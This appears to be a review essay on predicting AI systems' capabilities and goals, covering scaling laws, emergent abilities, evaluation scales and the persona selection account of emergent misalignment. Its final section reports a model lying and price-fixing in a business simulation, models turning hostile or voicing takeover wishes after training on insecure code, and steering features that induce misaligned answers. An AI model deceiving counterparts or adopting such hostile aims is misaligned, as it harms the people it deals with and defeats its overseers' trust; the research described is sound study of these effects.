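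Together these imply that $v(\text{ATP}) \le 0$, so if a cell runs both, no set of values in which energy has positive value fits its behavior. This is the same argument as the money pump, with ATP in place of euros. The prediction is less obvious when a wasteful loop passes through dozens of reactions, none of which looks wasteful alone.

To extend the argument from utility to *expected* utility, Wentworth considered resources that organisms store, such as fat. The value of a stored resource should be a weighted average of its value in each environment the organism might encounter. The weights should be the same for every resource, as if the organism had consistent beliefs about the future.

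Wentworth expected exceptions, because cells sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to be able to respond quickly, particularly in signaling networks. He predicted that when a cell seems to waste resources, biologists who investigate will find that the waste does something useful. If they found nothing, he said, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

One reader worried that this would protect the theory from any failed prediction. Another defended it by comparing it to how we would treat an engine that seems to beat the thermodynamic limit: it is sensible to look for a hidden energy source before doubting the law. The comparison is fair as long as the search can fail. An engineer can measure all the energy entering an engine, but a biologist can nearly always imagine another purpose a wasteful reaction might serve.

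Wentworth had seen no experimental results when he made the prediction, and nobody appears to have published a direct test since, but biologists have done related work. A standard technique called flux balance analysis assumes that a bacterium makes the best use of limited nutrients, usually to grow as fast as possible, and calculates how fast each reaction should run. The calculation also assigns each substance a value, much like Wentworth's values. It often predicts growth well, but biologists have also found cells running opposing reactions at the same time, which uses up energy.

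Ngo welcomed the example and wanted more like it. A successful direct test would be good evidence that strong selection removes waste in a system nobody designed. It would be weaker evidence about AI, because biologists already know what natural selection favours in bacteria, while the goals of a future AI may be unknown. Wentworth noted that an agent with plenty of resources can reach its goals without being very efficient, so a powerful AI might have less need to avoid waste than a bacterium.

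### Which abstractions to trust

Yudkowsky had argued about a similar problem with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, when they debated whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. In *The First World Takeover*, Yudkowsky wrote that the first molecule that copied itself had no precedent, and that someone who had watched the universe up to then would have thought the idea of a squirrel was madness. He thought a self-improving AI would be similarly unprecedented.

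Hanson replied that people always understand new things through abstractions, which leave out some details to emphasise others. To work out how hard a hammer hits, you need its length and the mass of its head, but not its colour. Its colour and texture matter if you want to hang it on a wall, and it may then be useful to compare it to a mask. Hanson favoured using abstractions from the study of innovation and economic growth to understand the arrival of machine minds, and he grouped AI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which had all sped up growth.

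Yudkowsky (2008) replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, which distinguished categories based on similarities from categories based on reasoning about causes. You can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people. You can also predict it from his biochemistry and how the poison acts on nerves and muscles, even if you have never seen anyone drink it. He argued that grouping farming with self-improving AI assumes most of the conclusion. Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had tested the abstractions of growth economics over decades.

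Yudkowsky preferred to reason from optimisation, meaning the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Evolution does this, and so do people, but neither had been able to redesign the process doing the work. An AI that rewrote itself could. He compared this to a wheelbarrow that moves faster the further someone has pushed it. If $x$ is the AI's ability to improve itself, a simple way to write the idea is

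$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k x^{a}$$

Growth is exponential when $a$ is 1 and slower than exponential when $a$ is below 1. When $a$ is above 1, $x$ becomes infinite in a finite time, which in practice means that it grows until something else stops it. So the forecast depends almost entirely on $a$, and knowing that the AI improves itself doesn't determine $a$. As evidence that returns would not fall too steeply, Yudkowsky cited evolution, which had produced humans without needing exponentially more time for each improvement. He called this "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

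He also had a good objection to Hanson's method. It seemed to forecast an economy that doubles every month whether the next great invention was a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, and that forecast could hardly be right for both. Even if the growth record is well tested, someone has to decide which new events belong in it.

Neither man foresaw how AI would advance over the next decade. In his 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he had focused on self-improvement and missed the more boring possibility that developers would get powerful systems by using far more computing power. He didn't think this refuted his abstraction, because he had always expected self-improvement to matter mainly after AI had become quite capable. In his view, he had argued about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that a forecast from an abstraction also assumes that nothing else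 will make the abstraction much less relevant, and that a surprise of this size should have reduced people's confidence in it. That seems right, because a sound causal argument can still give a bad forecast if some other cause takes effect first.

Hanson soon turned his side of the dispute into general advice. As MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*, summarised it, people should not invent abstractions only for distant things, and should check that the ones they use also work close to home. Hanson later wrote in *Vet Abstractions* that his main criticism of AI risk discussions was that they lacked such checking. He suggested testing an abstraction's claims on known examples and checking whether related abstractions give compatible answers. A reader objected that pre-modern medicine had many respected scholars and still got most things wrong, so vetting needs experiments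 or proofs as well as a scholarly community. Wentworth's bacteria example would meet both standards, since it applies utility theory to something biologists can measure.

### No free lunch

People sometimes claim that general intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. Suppose that a search method tries one option after another, never the same one twice, and sees the score of each. Let $f$ be the function that assigns scores to options, and let $y_1, \dots, y_m$ be the scores seen in the first $m$ tries. For any two search methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

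$$\sum_{f} P(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid f, a_1) = \sum_{f} P(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid f, a_2)$$

where the sum covers every possible function from a finite set of options to a finite set of scores. Averaged over all of these functions, no method finds high scores faster than any other. Looking for a mountain's summit by walking downhill works as well as walking uphill.

The version for prediction is easier to see. If you look at the first two of three on/off switches and guess the third, any rule you use will be right in exactly four of the eight possible settings. For every setting in which your guess is right, there is another that differs only in the third switch, where the same guess is wrong.

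The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a system that beats every other on average across all conceivable worlds, if each world counts equally. But nearly all of those worlds have no pattern to learn. Fewer than one in 500 sequences of 1,000 zeros and ones has a description at least ten digits shorter than the sequence itself. The real world is full of patterns. Objects that fell yesterday usually fall today, and the ground near a high point is usually high. The theorem allows one system to outperform people at every task they will ever meet, as long as it would do worse in worlds that don't exist.

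It does matter for the search for general laws, because it shows that no law about successful thinking can be entirely independent of the world the thinker lives in. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, defined the universal intelligence $\Upsilon$ of an agent $\pi$ as a weighted sum of how well it does, $V_\mu^\pi$, in every environment $\mu$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

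If all possible environments had equal weight, every agent would get the same score, for much the same reason as with the switches, so any ranking of agents depends on the weights $w_\mu$. AIXI depends on its prior for a similar reason.

### One capacity or many?

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) uses this formula as an example of "intelligence realism". Realists think that intelligence is a single capacity that different systems have to different degrees. Pluralists think that there are many capacities, each suited to a particular setting, and that no common scale can rank them. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This method works well on featureless ground but would work very badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful.

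A realist can reply that ants and people both solve the problem of path planning, in different ways. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description people impose on the ant. But as Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge, if pluralists count every strategy that works in its own setting as intelligent, they must also count nearly every surviving species as intelligent, and "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything.

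The two views lead researchers to build different tests. Realists favour tests that combine many tasks into one score, such as BIG-Bench, or that aim to measure general reasoning, such as ARC, which uses visual puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule. Pluralists prefer separate tests for separate abilities, such as FANToM, which tests whether a model can keep track of what different people know. They also favour ConceptARC, which groups ARC-like puzzles by concept. The puzzles are so similar that ARC and ConceptARC differ largely in whether researchers report one score or several.

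Realists and pluralists also interpret the same results differently. When larger models improve smoothly on many tasks, as scaling laws describe, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see models getting better at the tests people chose to give them. When a model fails at planning or at reasoning about cause and effect, realists look for a missing component that more training might supply. Pluralists suspect that the model works fundamentally differently from a person.

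Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, who saw GPT-4 as an early and incomplete general intelligence, with a 2021 essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Mitchell quoted a remark that such claims are like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The example is weaker because Mitchell wrote two years before GPT-4's release, so part of the contrast may come from the models each had seen.

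Many researchers hold a mixture of the two views. Someone might believe that all intelligence rests on one process and still test each ability separately, because nobody yet has a good way to measure the process itself. If realists are right, a system's results on some tasks are good evidence of how it will do on very different ones, but if pluralists are right, a forecaster has to test each kind of task.

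### What evidence would help

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number called $g$. Realists think $g$ reflects a real capacity, while pluralists regard it as a useful statistic. Finding the same pattern in AI models would not show which view is right, because a model with more training data and computing power may improve at everything for many separate reasons. A single score would be stronger evidence for the realist view if it predicted how systems with very different designs but similar resources performed on unfamiliar tasks that researchers had chosen in advance.

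Pluralists would have a stronger case if systems kept the same uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses as they became more capable, particularly if more data and better training didn't remove the weaknesses. A list of things current models can't do is much weaker evidence. Several of the failures Oldenburg and colleagues cite come from 2023 and 2024 studies, and later models may not share them.

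Researchers could also test Yudkowsky's prediction that capable systems will weigh values against probabilities. They could measure a model's preferences in one setting, then give it a limited budget in a very different one and see whether it spends the money as those preferences imply. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this with open questions, and the largest models followed their fitted utilities just over 60% of the time. If that figure rose towards 100% as models solved harder problems, and held for actions as well as answers, Ngo would have the kind of advance prediction he asked for. If it stayed near 60% in models that far outperform people, his suspicion that a much smarter agent could remain an odd assembly of parts would be much more plausible.

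## Predicting how well a trained model will perform

Researchers can also look for laws by measuring many AI models and fitting a formula to the results, without a theory of why the formula works. Language models suit this approach because developers train them in many sizes by much the same method. During training, a model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, usually called loss, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the token that came next.

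### The form of a scaling law

The best-known formula for this error, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) sets out and re-examines, is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is a minimum that no increase in model size or data can lower, because the preceding text doesn't always determine which word a writer will choose next. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

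Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published constants for the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022): $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $\alpha = 0.34$, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted error is

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

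An error of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14% ($e^{-1.94}$). According to the formula, unlimited parameters and data would raise this to only about 18%.

### The correction of 2022

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that error falls smoothly, following a power law, as model size and data increase. They concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Models built over the next two years were therefore very large relative to their training data. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

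Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with a little over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on four times the data, would make better use of the same computing power. They then built that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. The formula gives an error of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Their forecast is a good example of the advance prediction that Ngo wanted from expected utility theory, although it concerns how to use computing power in training, not what a model will do.

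The 2020 advice was mistaken, even though it also came from a formula that fitted its data well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake to extrapolating from the early stages of training runs, while *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) attributes the correction to larger experiments and better training settings.

Chinchilla's constants had a problem of their own. Training takes roughly $6ND$ calculations, and for a fixed budget the error is lowest when

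$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With the published constants, the left side is 0.028 for Chinchilla and the right side is 0.046. The formula therefore implies that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text, which contradicts the researchers' other two methods of estimating the best size. *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the formula and got constants that make the two sides almost equal, but the refit also raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82. The two fits' predictions differ by only 0.04 for Chinchilla, and by about 0.10 for a model with 10 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens. Long extrapolations rely on a floor that nobody has measured directly.

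The practical advice has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) distorted the parameter counts behind the analysis in several ways and found that the recommended ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, mostly held. The ratio stays nearly constant because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

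Many developers now ignore the ratio, which minimises error for a given training budget, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Companies such as Meta therefore train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. More seriously, the formula covers only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Much of recent models' ability comes from later reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful results, and from longer reasoning before they answer, and the formula includes neither. Developers also rarely publish the size of their leading models, so outsiders can't easily check the formula against them.

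### Predictable error, unpredictable abilities

A forecast of a model's error isn't enough to predict which tasks the model will be able to do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that predictable error encourages companies to build larger models, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what happens when people use those models. One of their examples of an unpredictable ability was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

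A change like this can be invisible in the average error because the average includes so many other tokens. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. Its error on those tokens falls by 4.5, but its average error falls by only 0.000045, which is about a thousandth of the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla and too small to detect in a scaling curve.

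Some abilities get worse for a while as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. In one test, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise from the odds, ignoring whether the gambler won. Larger models had been doing worse on this test until GPT-4 did very well, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that, by that definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from smaller models.

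Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right to succeed. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
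|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Between the second row and the fifth, the model's chance of getting each step right rises modestly, from 0.8 to 0.95, but its success on the whole task rises from about 11% to 60%. With a 0.5 chance at each step, it would probably fail every question in a 100-question test, so a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only for an exactly correct answer. They also made ordinary image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by using similarly harsh scoring.

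This explains many jumps convincingly, and it gives forecasters a useful task, measuring the steps. The jumps still matter, though. Someone worried that a model could carry out a ten-step cyberattack cares about the right-hand column, because an attack that fails at step nine may achieve nothing. Forecasters also have to know what the steps are before any model can complete them, and whether the mistakes are independent. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better than the table's figures.

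*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that smoother scores flatten some jumps in performance, but that others remain when researchers compare repeated training runs. Models that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it. The share of runs that acquire the ability may still rise gradually with model size. In that case, a forecaster could predict the share fairly well and still not know whether the next model will have the ability.

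### Rating tasks on general scales

A scaling law does not account for the content of a task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to predict success on each question from what the question requires in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; revised version in *Nature*, April 2026). Their study is the most direct test so far of whether general cognitive dimensions can predict specific results.

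An average score is little help in predicting whether a model will get a particular question right. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but using that figure as a forecast would give the easiest problem and the hardest the same chance of being solved. The researchers therefore rated every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. Another measures how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised a common one. The last measures how much work the question involves, because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, although they need no more mathematical skill.

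The ratings run from 0 to 5 or above, and Zhou and colleagues intended each extra level to mean that about a tenth as many people could succeed. At level 3, a group should need about 1,000 people to have a 95% chance that at least one answers correctly. At level 5, it should need about 100,000.

GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with theirs. The team then gave the whole set to 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The weakest answered 10% correctly and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, answered 84%. All 15 are now well behind the leading models.

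A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided the question isn't more demanding on any other scale. A small DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logic. It got 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically need only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logic. It got 13.3% on the hard version of a test based on mathematical olympiads, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. It did slightly worse on GPQA, a science test, than on the easy version of the olympiad test, because GPQA requires specialist knowledge, even though it needs less reasoning.

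### How well the ratings predict success

To test prediction, the researchers trained a simple statistical program for each model. The program estimated the model's chance of answering a question correctly, using the 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess, but not the question itself. They scored the program by AUROC, the probability that it gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, as does giving every question the model's average success rate, and perfect ranking scores 1.

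The table shows average results over all 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. "Familiar tasks" means new questions from tasks the program had trained on.

| What the program knew about each question | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 figures | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Only the 16 for abilities and knowledge | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only unusualness, amount of work and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

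The program was also well calibrated, with its probabilities off by about 4 percentage points on average on new benchmarks. A language model given the full questions matched the program on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The language model took about 300 hours to train on a graphics chip, while the program took four seconds, not counting the time GPT-4o took to produce the ratings.

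These results are impressive, and the second row shows that the cognitive ratings alone provide most of the full set's predictive power. But the third row gives reason for caution, because three features that have little to do with thinking, such as whether a question is multiple choice, also predict a good deal of success. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, this rating alone scored 0.73 on familiar tasks. The 18 scales improve on that score a lot, which somewhat supports the pluralists' practice of measuring abilities separately.

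Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that needs no training beyond the measured abilities. If a model has ability $a$ on a scale and the question demands $d$, the formula gives it a chance on that scale of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - d)}}$$

A model with an ability of 4.5 therefore has a 92% chance of succeeding when the demand is 2 and a 38% chance when it is 5. An average that gives extra weight to the weakest areas then combines the scales into one forecast. This forecast scored 0.76, which is good for a rule that only compares what the system can do with what the task needs. However, its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points, so it is better at ranking questions than at estimating the chance of success.

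The evidence is weakest for the most capable models. The preprint reports that AUROC fell on new benchmarks by 0.05 to 0.11 for models that reason at length before answering, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. That is plausible, and better tests could fix the problem, but these are the models forecasters most need help predicting.

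The program predicts whether a model will answer correctly, not what it will write. It doesn't need to know the answer, just as a novice can expect Deep Blue to win without knowing which moves it will make. The researchers kept only questions with definite answers that two AI graders could mark consistently, so the results don't cover open-ended work such as running a company's email for a week. The ability to do something also doesn't show that a model will do it. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by one of the co-authors, discusses extending the approach from abilities to propensities, or what a system tends to do.

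Other researchers have begun to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for a full benchmark and take less compute to run.

### Trends in overall capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a Capabilities Index that combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

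Extending the index's trend can predict later scores well, but only while the growth rate holds. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, put recent growth at about 15 points a year. Adding 13 months of growth at that rate to GPT-5's score gives about 166, very close to Astra's score. But the same analysis found that growth had been about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, so the earlier rate was about 8 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4's score would have given about 153 for September 2026. Nothing in the earlier scores showed that growth was about to speed up.

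Zhou and colleagues criticise indexes of this general kind because each model's score depends on which other models and tests are in the collection. Epoch's score for o1, for instance, rose from 142.3 to 142.7 between editions, though the model hadn't changed. A shift that small hardly matters for following the overall trend. The more important limitation is that a hospital can't tell from a score of 167 whether Astra will misread a particular scan. To predict that, it would need to know what reading the scan requires and how good Astra is at those things.

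### Tasks that people cannot do

The scales are hard to use for forecasting a superintelligence's performance because their levels depend on how many people must attempt a question for one to succeed. A question at level 10 would need ten billion people, more than are alive, and a problem that nobody has ever solved has no level under this definition.

Even the existing levels are rough. Zhou and colleagues chose them partly from education statistics and left proper calibration to later work. They suggest that a classic test of whether a child understands that another person holds a false belief may be level 4 for understanding other minds. Most five-year-olds pass that test, but level 4 should mean that only about one person in 10,000 does.

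The battery also has few good questions at level 5 or above, and the best models still got many of those right. Several of their measured abilities are therefore above 5, and those figures are extrapolations. To fit the curves, the researchers assumed that success falls to zero by level 20 and gave that assumption half of the total weight. This is reasonable, but it means that a measured ability of 7 depends partly on the assumption.

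METR's measurements have a similar limit. METR reports the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 it said that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Adding longer tasks would extend the range, but a task that no person can finish has no length on this scale.

People can sometimes rate a task that they can't do. Anyone can see that multiplying two thousand-digit numbers takes more work than multiplying two ten-digit numbers, and a mathematician may be able to tell which areas of knowledge an unsolved problem draws on. It is harder to judge how difficult it would be to find the idea that solves the problem. The human raters in the study already disagreed about some questions beyond their expertise.

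More capable AI systems could do the rating instead. GPT-4o agreed with people more closely than a small Llama model did, and its ratings predicted success better. On tasks beyond human ability, researchers could not compare the ratings with people's, but they could still check whether the ratings predicted which systems succeed, at least where software can verify the answer, as it can for a formal proof. They could also abandon human ratings and rank tasks by which AI systems solve them. The scale would then depend on which systems exist, which Zhou and colleagues set out to avoid, and it could not measure the difficulty of a task that no system had yet solved.

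## Predicting the goals and character that training produces

To predict what an AI system will do, a forecaster needs to know what it will try to do as well as which tasks it can do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs.

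Two of Bostrom's routes are meant to supply the missing information, one from the goal that designers set and the other from motives that a system inherits from a human. Neither fits language models exactly, because nobody writes a goal into them or copies them from a brain. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pre-training. In post-training, developers then adjust the model to reply better in conversation, reinforcing helpful and accurate answers and discouraging harmful ones.

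The design route therefore works for language models only if developers can predict what a model will learn from the answers they reward. The case for inheritance is less obvious. Bostrom warned against assuming that an AI would have human motives. He thought it could be less like us than a space alien, which would have evolved and so might care about food, injury or offspring. But a system that learns from human writing might pick up human motives from it.

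### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues gave a language model extra training on insecure code, and it became hostile in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The comments on an online copy of *The persona selection model*, the essay by Marks and colleagues, include one of the training examples. In it, a user building a health app asks the model to fill in a missing part of the program. The answer loads patients' insurance data with a Python function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data. The answer doesn't mention the risk. One of the essay's authors estimates that about a sixth of the examples insert a command that gives everyone full access to a file.

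After this training, the model sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to the essay, broadly malicious behaviour is still quite rare in such models, but more common than before the training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a 2026 follow-up by Betley and colleagues distinguished the effect from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Their models could still refuse directly harmful requests while giving worse answers to open-ended questions.

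A model trained on the same insecure code doesn't become broadly misaligned if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security. So the insecure code can't be the whole cause of the misalignment.

Other researchers produced the same effect without code, by training three families of models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The effects of training can also spread in odd but harmless ways. A model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were still the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states.

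This counts against the design route. A developer who trained a model on insecure code would have correctly predicted that it would write insecure code, but would have missed the more important change. The result also surprised many researchers and, according to the essay, changed the minds of several who had doubted the explanation that Marks and colleagues now favour.

### Training as evidence about a character

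Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think a model learns to imitate a huge range of characters during pre-training, because predicting what people will write requires some idea of what they believe and want. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, which the researchers call the Assistant. They recommend predicting what the system will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

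On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ a request and $y$ the answer in the training data, then

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Training a model on an answer makes characters who would probably give that answer more likely, and the others less likely. Suppose a model initially assigns almost all its probability to the Assistant being an honest programmer, either competent or careless. Suppose also that a competent programmer puts an unrequested vulnerability into 1% of answers, a careless one into 10% and a malicious one into 50%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

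| Character | At the start | After one insecure answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 79% | 24% | 2% |
| Careless | 20% | 61% | 44% |
| Malicious | 1% | 15% | 55% |

A malicious programmer is also more likely to want to hurt people, so the change affects conversations about other subjects. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters might have supplied it, and the percentages would have stayed the same. This would explain why changing the request prevents the effect.

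Taken literally, the formula with these numbers predicts that after ten examples the model should be almost certain the Assistant is malicious, but real models remain well behaved most of the time. Marks and colleagues also think that treating training as only this kind of updating is somewhat too strong.

One reader objected that the theory would have fitted the opposite result just as well. The internet has many careless programmers and few malicious ones, so if the model had stayed friendly, people could have said it had correctly inferred carelessness. The essay's author replied that the examples look deliberate, and that the theory requires only that malice become more common than it was, not that it become the most likely explanation.

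The author seems right about the direction of the change, since the probability of malice rises in the table even while carelessness is still the better guess. But the reader has a point about its size. If careless programmers inserted vulnerabilities as often as malicious ones did, the probability of malice could never rise above about 5%, however many examples the model saw. Nobody had estimated those rates before the experiment, so the theory could have fit either a large effect or a barely noticeable one. The reader wanted the theory to make surprising predictions in advance, as Ngo wanted expected utility theory to do, but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

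### What a model inherits from text

Language models show signs of inheriting human traits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Developers had little apparent reason to reward any of this, so imitation is the more likely explanation.

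Bostrom's version of inheritance would copy one person, whose friends might be able to predict the copy's behavior fairly well. A language model is trained on text about millions of people, as well as fictional villains and killer robots. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by writing that the goal was making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

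So a forecaster who knows that a model inherits its character from text still doesn't know which character it will have. The forecaster also has to know what post-training selects, which brings back the problem with the design route. If the account is right, the two routes work together, because the text supplies the possible characters and the designers' choices make some more likely.

### Looking for the characters inside the model

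If training selects among characters that a model already knows, traces of those characters should appear in its activations. OpenAI researchers looked for them in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was more active in misaligned versions of the model. Increasing it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the original training text.

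*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this feature became more active when as little as 5% of the extra training data was incorrect. Developers could therefore monitor the feature to detect suspicious data, perhaps before anyone noticed bad behaviour.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on four models whose internals are public. Amplifying single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering misaligned models the other way brought them nearly back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency, as one would expect from the account of Marks and colleagues.

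*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotion could be detected as accurately in the activations of models that had only been pre-trained as in those of finished assistants. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers gathering this kind of evidence may miss features that a model learns later, because those it carries over from human text may be easier for people to recognise.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that measurements taken before the extra training can predict its effects, at least in part. The model's activations in response to the test questions, recorded before it had seen any of the harmful data, could predict how badly it would later answer each question. In experiments with synthetic data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further from tasks the model had already learned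 to do well than from tasks that were hard for it.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that emergent misalignment might come and go with small changes in the experiment, which would make these forecasts of little use. Its experiments produced the effect, but the results were very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers found that this was largely due to differences in answer length. After they evened out the lengths, they could still make the models worse and then better again repeatedly. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

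Misalignment is also hard to measure. Researchers usually report a single rate of misaligned answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that this rate depends on which questions they ask, who judges the answers and how bad an answer must be to count as misaligned. The rate can also make a model that has only become less competent look misaligned. Measuring eight behaviours separately showed that models with similar overall rates misbehaved in very different ways. A forecaster could therefore predict the overall rate correctly and still be wrong about what the model will do.

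### Predictions that came first

Most of the evidence that Marks and colleagues cite is older than their essay, but at least one study is an exception. Their account implies that adding stories about admirable AI systems to a model's pre-training text should make the finished assistant behave better, because it would have better role models. Tice and colleagues tested this in 2026 and found that more descriptions of well-behaved AI in the pre-training text led to better behaviour after post-training, while more descriptions of malicious AI led to worse behaviour. Marks and colleagues say that their original draft was complete before this study came out. Since the draft wasn't public, this falls slightly short of the advance prediction that the critic asked for.

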